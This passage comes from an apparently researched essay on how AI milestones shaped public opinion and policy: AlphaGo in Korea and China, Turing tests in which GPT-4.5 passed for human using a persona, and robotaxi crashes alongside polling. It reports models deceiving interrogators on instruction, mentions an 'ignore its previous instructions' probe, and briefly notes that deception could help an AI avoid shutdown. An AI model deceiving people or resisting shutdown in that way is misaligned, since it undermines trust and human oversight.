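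For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about the match. They spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a human, and feared that it might return as a threat to their existence. Bory found that DeepMind and the media had described people working together with a transparent, un-humanlike machine, a much friendlier story than IBM told in 1997, but the people Oh and colleagues interviewed still saw a confrontation. The interviews are some of the best evidence that a game match could make people think about AI risk, but 22 are too few to show how common the reaction was. They also don't show how the same people felt before the match or whether the fear lasted.

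The demands that reached the government were about catching up in AI. The day after the final game, an editorial in the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, published in English as Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock*, blamed the country's lag on its industry's focus on hardware such as memory chips. It called for changes to the law to speed up investment in research, and for schooling that prepared young people for an age of AI. The government soon announced it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI research over five years. According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the money would support a research center that several private companies were setting up near Seoul. President Park Geun-hye also created a council to overhaul the country's research and development.

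Maeng (2018) notes in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* that the phrase "AlphaGo shock" became a buzzword alongside "the Fourth Industrial Revolution". In December 2016 the South Korean government issued a longer-term plan for an "intelligent information society", whose title included the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Sung and Hwang (2017) say in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* that the match had made such terms familiar to the public.

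Kingdon's theory that policymakers attach problems to solutions they already have may explain why a frightening defeat led to more spending on the technology people feared. The ministry knew how to pay for research, and companies were ready to build a center. A proposal to limit AI would have had no such backing. The defeat also immediately hurt national pride, because a foreign company had beaten a Korean champion, and a stronger Korean AI industry was an obvious remedy.

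### China's "Sputnik moment"

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked Go player. The Chinese government blocked live coverage of the match. On July 20 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. The plan called for China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025 and become the "primary" center of AI innovation by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) gives the economic targets. The core AI industry's output, about 10 billion yuan in 2016, was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

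Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a part in these ambitions, and compared AlphaGo's success to Sputnik. Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) repeated the comparison that year. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, made the same claim in a book extract published by TVO. These people were well placed to know, but the professors were anonymous, and an investor in Chinese technology has reason to favor a dramatic account of its rise.

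There is other evidence that the match got the attention of Chinese officials. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In April 2016 military thinkers attended a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. As Ding points out, though, much of the planning had begun earlier:

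- A long-term science plan issued in 2006 had already set up the kind of state-funded "megaproject" that AI later became, and committed China to developing its own technology.
- The Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the US Defense Department announced a new technology strategy in 2014.
- The "Internet Plus" program of 2015 was closely linked to AI.
- Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets, as New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) describes.

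The dates after the match do not fit a sudden change of course very well either. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost, the government named 15 megaprojects for the years to 2030, and AI was not among them. Officials added it in February 2017. By then the Obama administration had published reports on AI, and some analysts saw similarities between them and the Chinese plan. The first of these reports coincided with another large spike in Baidu searches. Ke Jie's defeat came only two months before the plan, which left very little time to draft a national strategy. The China specialist Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot, but a legacy of central planning" in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*.

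AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority in China and may have brought the plan forward, but the planning had already begun. This fits Birkland's view that events usually speed up something already under way. Some people in China saw AI as more than a race. Researchers at the technology company Tencent published a book that discussed AI safety principles and called for "strong regulations", although other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such calls. The plan's main goals were still growth and leadership.

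The comparison with Sputnik returned in January 2025, with the countries' roles reversed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump described it as a wake-up call for American industry to compete harder. The release was a shock because a Chinese company had come so close to the American leaders. R1 itself did little that was new, since OpenAI already had a model of the same kind.

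### What the polls show

Nobody seems to have asked the public the same question about AI risk before and after any of these matches. Two British polls from March 2016 are sometimes useful as snapshots, but neither can show a change in opinion. In the week AlphaGo won, the British Science Association published a survey in which 36% feared that AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared that it would take over jobs. On March 18, three days after the final game, YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 British adults whether they were more excited or afraid about AI's future. The three answers got 31%, 32% and 37%, so excitement and fear were at most six points apart.

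The closest thing to a repeated question is about robots. The Eurobarometer, a survey run for the European Union, interviewed random samples in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. The Lee Sedol match took place between the last two surveys. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analyzed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. Higher scores in the table mean more favorable attitudes.

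| Average score, from 0 to 9 | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Comfort with a robot performing surgery on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |

Europeans' general view of robots was already worsening before AlphaGo's match, and it worsened by a similar amount in the period that included the match. Their comfort with robots at work also fell, but nearly all of that drop came in the 27 months after December 2014. AlphaGo could have contributed, but so could anything else that happened in that time. Interviewers had also begun by describing a robot as a machine that might help in a factory, clean or search for disaster victims, which is very different from a program that plays Go. And Europeans became slightly more willing to let a robot operate on them, the opposite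 of what we would expect if the match had made them more afraid of capable machines in general. Worry about jobs fits these answers better than worry about AI risk does.

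## Machines that pass for human in conversation

### Turing's two predictions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) argued that anyone who tried to decide whether machines can think from the ordinary meaning of the words would end up relying on something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

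Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The interrogator can ask about anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. An interrogator would recognize a machine that did arithmetic quickly and perfectly.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also expected "general educated opinion" to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

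Turing never said what score would count as a pass. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure is part of his forecast, not the test. In 1952 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed, according to Oxford University Press. This is consistent with his forecast if fooling three in ten interrogators for five minutes falls well short of passing.

### Early claims and near misses

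In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by giving stock replies to key words. It could not have passed the Turing test, but some users believed it understood them and asked to be left alone with it. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said his friend Weizenbaum was shocked that so simple a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Weizenbaum was alarmed by the users' reactions, not the program's abilities. Researchers still call the habit of seeing a mind in a simple program the ELIZA effect.

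From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize contest offered a silver medal to any chatbot that fooled half the judges in the three-player game, but none won it. In June 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human, and the organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that the organizers mistook Turing's forecast for a pass mark. The developers also presented the chatbot as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge.

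Google's Duplex impressed people when the company demonstrated it in May 2018. In recordings played on stage, it telephoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, and said "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person. The employees who answered gave no sign of noticing that the caller was a machine. The calls were not a Turing test, because the employees had no reason to suspect a machine and the conversations covered only bookings. Critics complained that Google had deceived the employees, and the company promised that Duplex would identify itself.

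In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He had been impressed by how it discussed emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google and most scientists rejected the claim. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a scholarly reply, treated the claim as part of a wider problem of researchers and journalists describing software in human terms. Lemoine knew he was talking to a machine, so LaMDA had not passed for human, and the Turing test does not measure sentience.

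The claims multiplied after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 *Nature* ran an article headlined "ChatGPT broke the Turing test". In "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and guessed which it was. *Who are you?* reports that they were right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against bots.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran more careful tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people judged the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figure was 54%, which Jones and Bergen called a pass.

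These were two-party tests, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. This format makes a machine's score of 54% hard to interpret. Real people in the same experiment convinced only 67% of their interrogators, so the pass mark could have been 50% or 67%. Interrogators who tend to be trusting also raise every machine's score.

### The 2025 experiment

The three-party game avoids both problems because the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine. If the interrogator cannot tell them apart, the machine should win half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) used this format in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the results in March 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026.

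The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator exchanged messages with the human witness and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person, how confident they were and why. The 1,023 rounds had a median of only eight messages.

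Three of the AI witnesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa 3.1, were large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check, because interrogators who were guessing or not paying attention would have chosen it as the human half the time.

Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the experiment. Others also received instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, a "persona" that Jones and Bergen had chosen after trying five prompts. The table shows how often interrogators picked each machine over the real person.

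| AI witness | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, participants in both groups chose it as the human over the real person more often than chance would explain. For LLaMa 3.1, this was true only of the Prolific participants. The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch, but most of them still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human.

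Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to see whether five minutes was too short. It had 205 participants and 396 games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

### Why the persona mattered

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more intelligent. Companies train chatbots to be polite, thorough assistants, and people have learned to recognize the style. Jones told Popular Science that one of the main difficulties was "getting [the model] to not do stuff that ChatGPT does", such as always writing in complete sentences. Typos were also hard to imitate, because a model told to make spelling mistakes put one in every word.

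This disguise suited the way interrogators questioned witnesses. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To explain their choices, they mostly cited the witness's writing style and the flow of the conversation. The few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

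Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how human a witness seems, which depends on what interrogators expect of people and machines. That would explain how a machine could outscore real people, who had no instructions on how to seem human. The persona prompt accounts for most of the gap that press reports showed between GPT-4.5, at 73%, and the older GPT-4o, at 21%. GPT-4o did not have the persona in this experiment. In an earlier two-party test it did, and people judged it human 77% of the time.

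The result still depended on the models' ability to hold a conversation. No prompt could have made ELIZA keep up a conversation about anything an interrogator raised. The persona removed the signs that gave the models away, but they still had to understand the messages and reply sensibly for up to 15 minutes.

### Stricter tests, another language and speech

Temtsin and colleagues argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions properly, and that short games help machines pass. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and set no time limit. The interrogators took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of the 37 identified the machine. In another 37 games, a man imitated a woman, as Turing had described, and only 16 interrogators (43%) answered correctly.

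The time limit probably does not explain the difference from Jones and Bergen's results. In Temtsin and colleagues' data, longer games did not make interrogators significantly more accurate, and two models had passed the 15-minute test. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it had GPT-4-Turbo answer in formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is a strange way for a student to chat.

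Turing proposed comparing how often interrogators are wrong when a machine plays the game with how often they are wrong when a man imitates a woman. That comparison would not clearly favor the skeptics either. Interrogators were right 27% of the time when they faced GPT-4.5 with its persona, and 43% were right when a man imitated a woman, although the two figures come from different experiments with different rules.

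A Finnish experiment addressed another objection, that models passed only in English and only with a prompt that researchers had perfected. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt for posing as a human. They expected the model to fail, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and the spoken language differs a lot from the written one. Of the judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three could not decide. In 23 exchanges, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in two and wrong in 15.

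With only 36 games, the judges could have been somewhat better than chance. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. Still, the result suggests that newer models need less help. The models of 2025 could act human but were not as good at working out "what it would take to appear human-like", as Bergen put it in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

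Passing for human was much harder in speech than in text for the systems available in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the machines to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

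The machines gave answers that made sense, but they spoke with too regular a rhythm, stressed the wrong words, and rarely hesitated or audibly breathed. The listeners could not ask their own questions, which should have made the machines harder to detect. Duplex had sounded more natural in 2018, but only in recordings that Google had selected, in which Duplex performed a task it was built for.

### Belief in a machine's mind, and fear of it

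The 2025 result got plenty of publicity, but journalists were unsure what it meant. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* asked, "This sounds…significant. But how, exactly?" It discussed consciousness and John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces convincing replies by following a rulebook. Jones said he was still struggling with what the result meant himself. Discover Magazine described a remarkable change in AI's ability to imitate conversation. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges* reported that some researchers did not take the result as a sign of human-level AI, and cited Melanie Mitchell's view that the test reflects human assumptions more than intelligence.

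The coverage was mostly about whether the machine could think, but Jones and Bergen were more worried about deception. They warned of "counterfeit people" who could win strangers' trust, spread misinformation or replace real friendships. Jones later described the test as "a game about lying for the models" and said they seemed very good at it. The ability to deceive people also matters for AI risk, because an AI trying to avoid being shut down could use it. But the models in the experiment lied because researchers had told them to, so the experiment demonstrated a capability and was not a warning shot.

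No survey seems to have measured opinion just before and just after the result. Several have asked whether people see minds in machines, as Turing predicted they would. In 2021 a survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, found that 18% of American adults thought some AI was already sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that the figure was about one in five in the 2023 wave, so this belief had barely changed despite Lemoine's claims and the release of ChatGPT.

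How many people attribute consciousness to AI depends heavily on how researchers ask. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that most of their American participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that people more familiar with AI attributed more. Saying that a chatbot might be slightly conscious is a much weaker claim than saying that sentient AI exists, so the two results do not conflict.

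Someone who thinks an AI has a mind may pity it or treat it as a friend rather than fear it, while someone who thinks it is only software may still fear what it will do. The Sentience Institute therefore measured the two attitudes separately. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans became more inclined to see minds in AI, felt more threatened by it and became more concerned about how AI systems are treated. These increases could share a cause without one leading to another, and the two surveys are too far apart to separate the effects of Lemoine's claims from those of ChatGPT or anything else that happened in 2022.

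In the same surveys, 69% of respondents would ban sentient AI and 63% would ban AI smarter than humans. The first figure is hard to interpret because people might want to protect themselves or to avoid creating something that could suffer. The second is closer to AI risk, but it concerns what a machine can do, whether or not it has feelings. In an experiment described in *The Embodied Hijack*, seeing a language model as having mental states did not affect people's trust in its advice in the same way as seeing it as intelligent.

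Turing's second prediction, that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has not come true, even among experts. In October 2025 computer scientists, philosophers and others met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of his paper, and speakers called for the test to be retired. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, since people are so easy to fool. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge called language models "just sequence prediction machines". Rapaport (2026) argues that Turing was still right that what matters is whether we take a machine to be intelligent, not what intelligence "really is". On that view, the opinions of users who confide in chatbots may matter more than those of the experts.

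### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Some governments now require bots to disclose that they are bots, but these laws do not seem to have been responses to a machine passing the test. California's Senate Bill 1001 bans using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. State Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced it in February 2018, when politicians were worried about automated social media accounts spreading propaganda. The Duplex demonstration that May did not prompt the bill, but it may have helped it pass. The governor signed it in September.

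The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 included a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The proposal came more than a year before Lemoine's claims and almost four years before Jones and Bergen's result. The law passed in 2024. In 2025 New York and California adopted rules for companion chatbots that include reminders that the user is not talking to a person. By then parents had blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, which was a more urgent reason to act.

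A disclosure law relies on whoever runs the bot to obey it. If people cannot recognize an undisclosed bot, they will not know when to complain. The 2025 result is therefore a good argument for finding other ways to enforce such laws, although it played no part in their creation.

### Why the reception was quiet

By March 2025 people had been using ChatGPT for more than two years, so a machine that could hold a conversation was no longer a surprise. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024, and roughly a quarter use them every day. Machines also gained the ability to pass for human in stages, with claims of success in 2014, 2023 and 2024 before the one in 2025. This was much too gradual to be a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

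However, familiarity explains the lack of surprise better than it explains attitudes to AI. Pew's respondents were more likely to expect AI to harm than benefit them, so using chatbots had not reassured them overall. Using an assistant that is openly an AI also teaches people little about how well it could pass for human.

With no agreed pass mark, anyone could also dismiss the result. Even on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk, a post titled *Large language models pass the Turing test* argued that we should not say so yet. Respected people could go on disagreeing about what the milestone meant, much as Yudkowsky predicted. The experts who accepted GPT-4.5's pass did not generally conclude that it was a human-level AI, which undermines Etzioni's reason for leaving the full test off his list of canaries.

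A clear pass mark might not have helped much. Nobody disputed that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but that match did not start a lasting rise in attention to AI either. People can accept that a machine has passed a test and then decide the test was poor, as the speakers at the Royal Society did.

Governments spent heavily to catch up with a foreign rival after Sputnik and AlphaGo, although neither event harmed anyone. The GPT-4.5 experiment also harmed nobody, but the model beat students and paid volunteers in a laboratory game, so no country had lost and no ministry had a program to expand. Harm seems to matter more for prompting restrictions than for drawing attention, since the companion chatbot laws followed reported deaths.

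The main reason for the quiet reception is that chatbots arrived gradually. This removed the surprise and gave people years to form opinions about the technology before anyone ran the three-party test. If a chatbot as capable as GPT-4.5 had appeared in 2014 instead of Eugene Goostman, the same score would probably have shocked people much more.

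## Driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles arrived gradually too, but unlike the chatbots in Turing tests, they have killed and injured people on public streets. Astro Teller, who ran the Alphabet division that developed Google's self-driving car, called such cars "a microcosm of the whole AI debate" at a 2016 roundtable described in *Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Bollier, 2017). He expected other kinds of robots to follow the path set by the regulation of cars, good or bad, and worried that alarm about the risks could needlessly derail the technology. If he was right, a serious crash might have changed what people thought of AI in general.

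### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for the first vehicle to drive itself along a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters got further than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won $2 million. Google hired engineers from several of the teams and in 2009 began its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Waymo started charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, at first usually with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public there rides with nobody behind the wheel.

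Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis in the United States, and several companies do so in China. The largest of these, Baidu's Apollo Go, had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025.

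The best figures for Waymo come from California, where companies must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier. Between July and September, Waymo's remote staff still had to help a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides.

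### The crashes and what regulators did

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while the backup driver at the wheel watched a television show on a phone. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it restarted its prediction of her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

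Uber stopped testing everywhere, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car, and sold the project two years later. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

Herzberg's death met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Yet Arizona let other companies continue testing, and Waymo launched its paid service a few miles away within nine months. A bill to exempt many self-driving cars from existing safety standards failed in Congress at the end of 2018. The crash gave its opponents another argument, but several senators had already been holding the bill up.

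The second major accident happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the collision as a less serious one and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them, because officials had not at first seen video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. It resumed supervised testing in other states in 2024 but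 never restarted its driverless service, which General Motors stopped funding that December. The suspension applied only to Cruise, and in March 2024, five months after the collision, California allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles.

Waymo's incidents in 2025 and 2026 did less harm. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Such recalls are usually software updates, and the cars stay on the road. That autumn, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had supposedly fixed the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December but refused the district's request to keep its cars off the streets while children were traveling to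 and from school.

In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, federal investigators opened another case, and the service continued. Waymo's longest interruption affected only freeway driving, which it halted for more than two months before resuming at the end of July 2026. Hubbard found that weekly rides in California were about 9% below June's level in July and August, then rose by about a quarter to a record in September.

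The rules that followed these incidents deal with traffic. Since 2021 the federal government has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. In 2023 the state legislature voted to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, which the truckers' union supported partly to protect jobs, but the governor vetoed the bill.

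### How safe the vehicles are

Most of the published evidence suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, where it would have expected about 26 from human drivers.

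Waymo helped write both studies, but outsiders can check many of the underlying crash reports, and an insurer has little reason to underestimate claims. A more independent study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), of the University of Central Florida, was less favorable. It matched crashes involving automated vehicles with similar crashes involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but they were about five times as likely as human drivers to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely to crash while turning. The data covered several companies and earlier versions of the technology.

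Deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone before we could be 95% confident that it was no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If r is the human death rate per mile, the chance of a fleet that is just as deadly driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

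n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

According to Hubbard, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the test would take about two years in that state alone. Any death during the test would lengthen it.

Waymo's California collision rate in that quarter was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures. California counts any contact, however minor, while human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper, so the rate can't be compared with ordinary accident statistics. It does show that the cars were improving, as Bostrom's scenario requires.

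### Fear of riding in a self-driving car

AAA, the American motoring association, has asked since 2016 whether people would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% of drivers said they would. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the share had dropped to 63% by December and was back up to 73% in April 2018, less than three weeks after Herzberg's death.

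AAA interviewed 1,004 people by telephone in the December survey and 1,014 in the April one, choosing the numbers at random. Franklin's formula for the margin of error on the change gives:

1.96 × √( 0.63 × 0.37/1,004 + 0.73 × 0.27/1,014 ) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points

The margin of error for the difference is about 4.8 points after adjusting for weighting with the design effect of 1.42 that ABC News found in its own polls. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) gives a margin of 4 points for the April survey alone. If December's was the same, the margin for the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The 10-point rise is larger than any of these margins, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

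It is harder to say whether Herzberg's death caused the rise. A Tesla driver died in California five days after the Tempe crash, and investigators were looking into the car's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs a driver's supervision. Answers to the question can also change a lot without a crash. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose the following spring, and after both deaths it was still 5 points lower than in early 2017. The crashes may therefore have cut short a growing acceptance of the technology without making people more afraid than they were in early 2017.

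AAA's 2017 and 2018 figures on sharing the road with self-driving cars do not measure a change in opinion, because the questions differed. In January 2017, 54% said they would feel less safe driving near a self-driving car (AAA, 2017). In 2018, 63% said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near one, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018).

The increase lasted at least until January 2019, when AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reported that 71% were afraid. AAA then moved from telephone interviews to a mostly online panel, also recruited at random, and warned that the results were not comparable. The share who said they were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 28% in the first survey with the new method, AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020). People probably find it easier to choose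 "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer, so the lower levels of fear after 2019 may be due more to the new method than to a change in opinion.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Method |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | telephone |
| December 2017 | 63% | telephone |
| April 2018 | 73% | telephone |
| January 2019 | 71% | telephone |
| 2022 | 55% | mostly online |
| 2023 | 68% | mostly online |
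| 2024 | 66% | mostly online |
| 2025 | 61% | mostly online |

Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* covers the rise from 55% to 68%, the largest in the series. No single crash explains it. AAA published the result in March 2023, seven months before the Cruise collision. The next survey came after Cruise had lost its permits, and fear had not risen further. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that 66% were afraid and another 25% were unsure. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, during the period of the sharp rise, so unease about AI may have spread to cars, the reverse of what Teller had in mind. But 2022 also brought plenty of news about Tesla's Autopilot and robotaxis blocking streets in San Francisco, and AAA did not ask people for their reasons.

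Fear of driverless vehicles fell 5 points from 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to a survey of 888 people that InsideEVs described. If about 1,000 people took part in 2024, the margin of error for the fall is 4.3 points before weighting and about 5.2 after it, so the change may not be real. In October 2026, Broderick (2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans might be warming to the cars.

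Another survey series gives less reason to expect this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by AAA, surveyed roughly 2,000 drivers a year from a randomly recruited panel. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in fully self-driving cars to prevent crashes and comfort with riding in a robotaxi both declined over the period. Trust in systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision increased. Comfort with self-driving trains also increased, which suggests that people were not simply turning against automation.

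The foundation also followed 316 people who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who at first preferred a car that could drive itself anywhere, 57% later chose less automation. But people who started at either end of the scale, wanting full automation or none, could only change their answers toward the middle, so careless answering alone would have produced some of this shift.

Penmetsa and colleagues (2021) compared Twitter posts about self-driving technology from before and after the crashes of March 2018, including the one in Tempe, and found that a larger share were negative afterwards. However, people who post about a crash are not typical of the public, and some probably mentioned the technology for the first time only because somebody had died.

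A Gallup survey taken a month after Herzberg's death suggests that people could be alarmed by the crash and still optimistic about the technology. In *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), 44% of 1,503 randomly chosen adults expected driverless cars to have a mostly positive effect on the number of accidents, and 36% expected a mostly negative one. Gallup had not asked the question before, so the crash may have reduced optimism without the survey showing it. Still, many people evidently expected the cars to make roads safer, even though most would have been afraid to ride in one.

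### Whether riding in one changes people's minds

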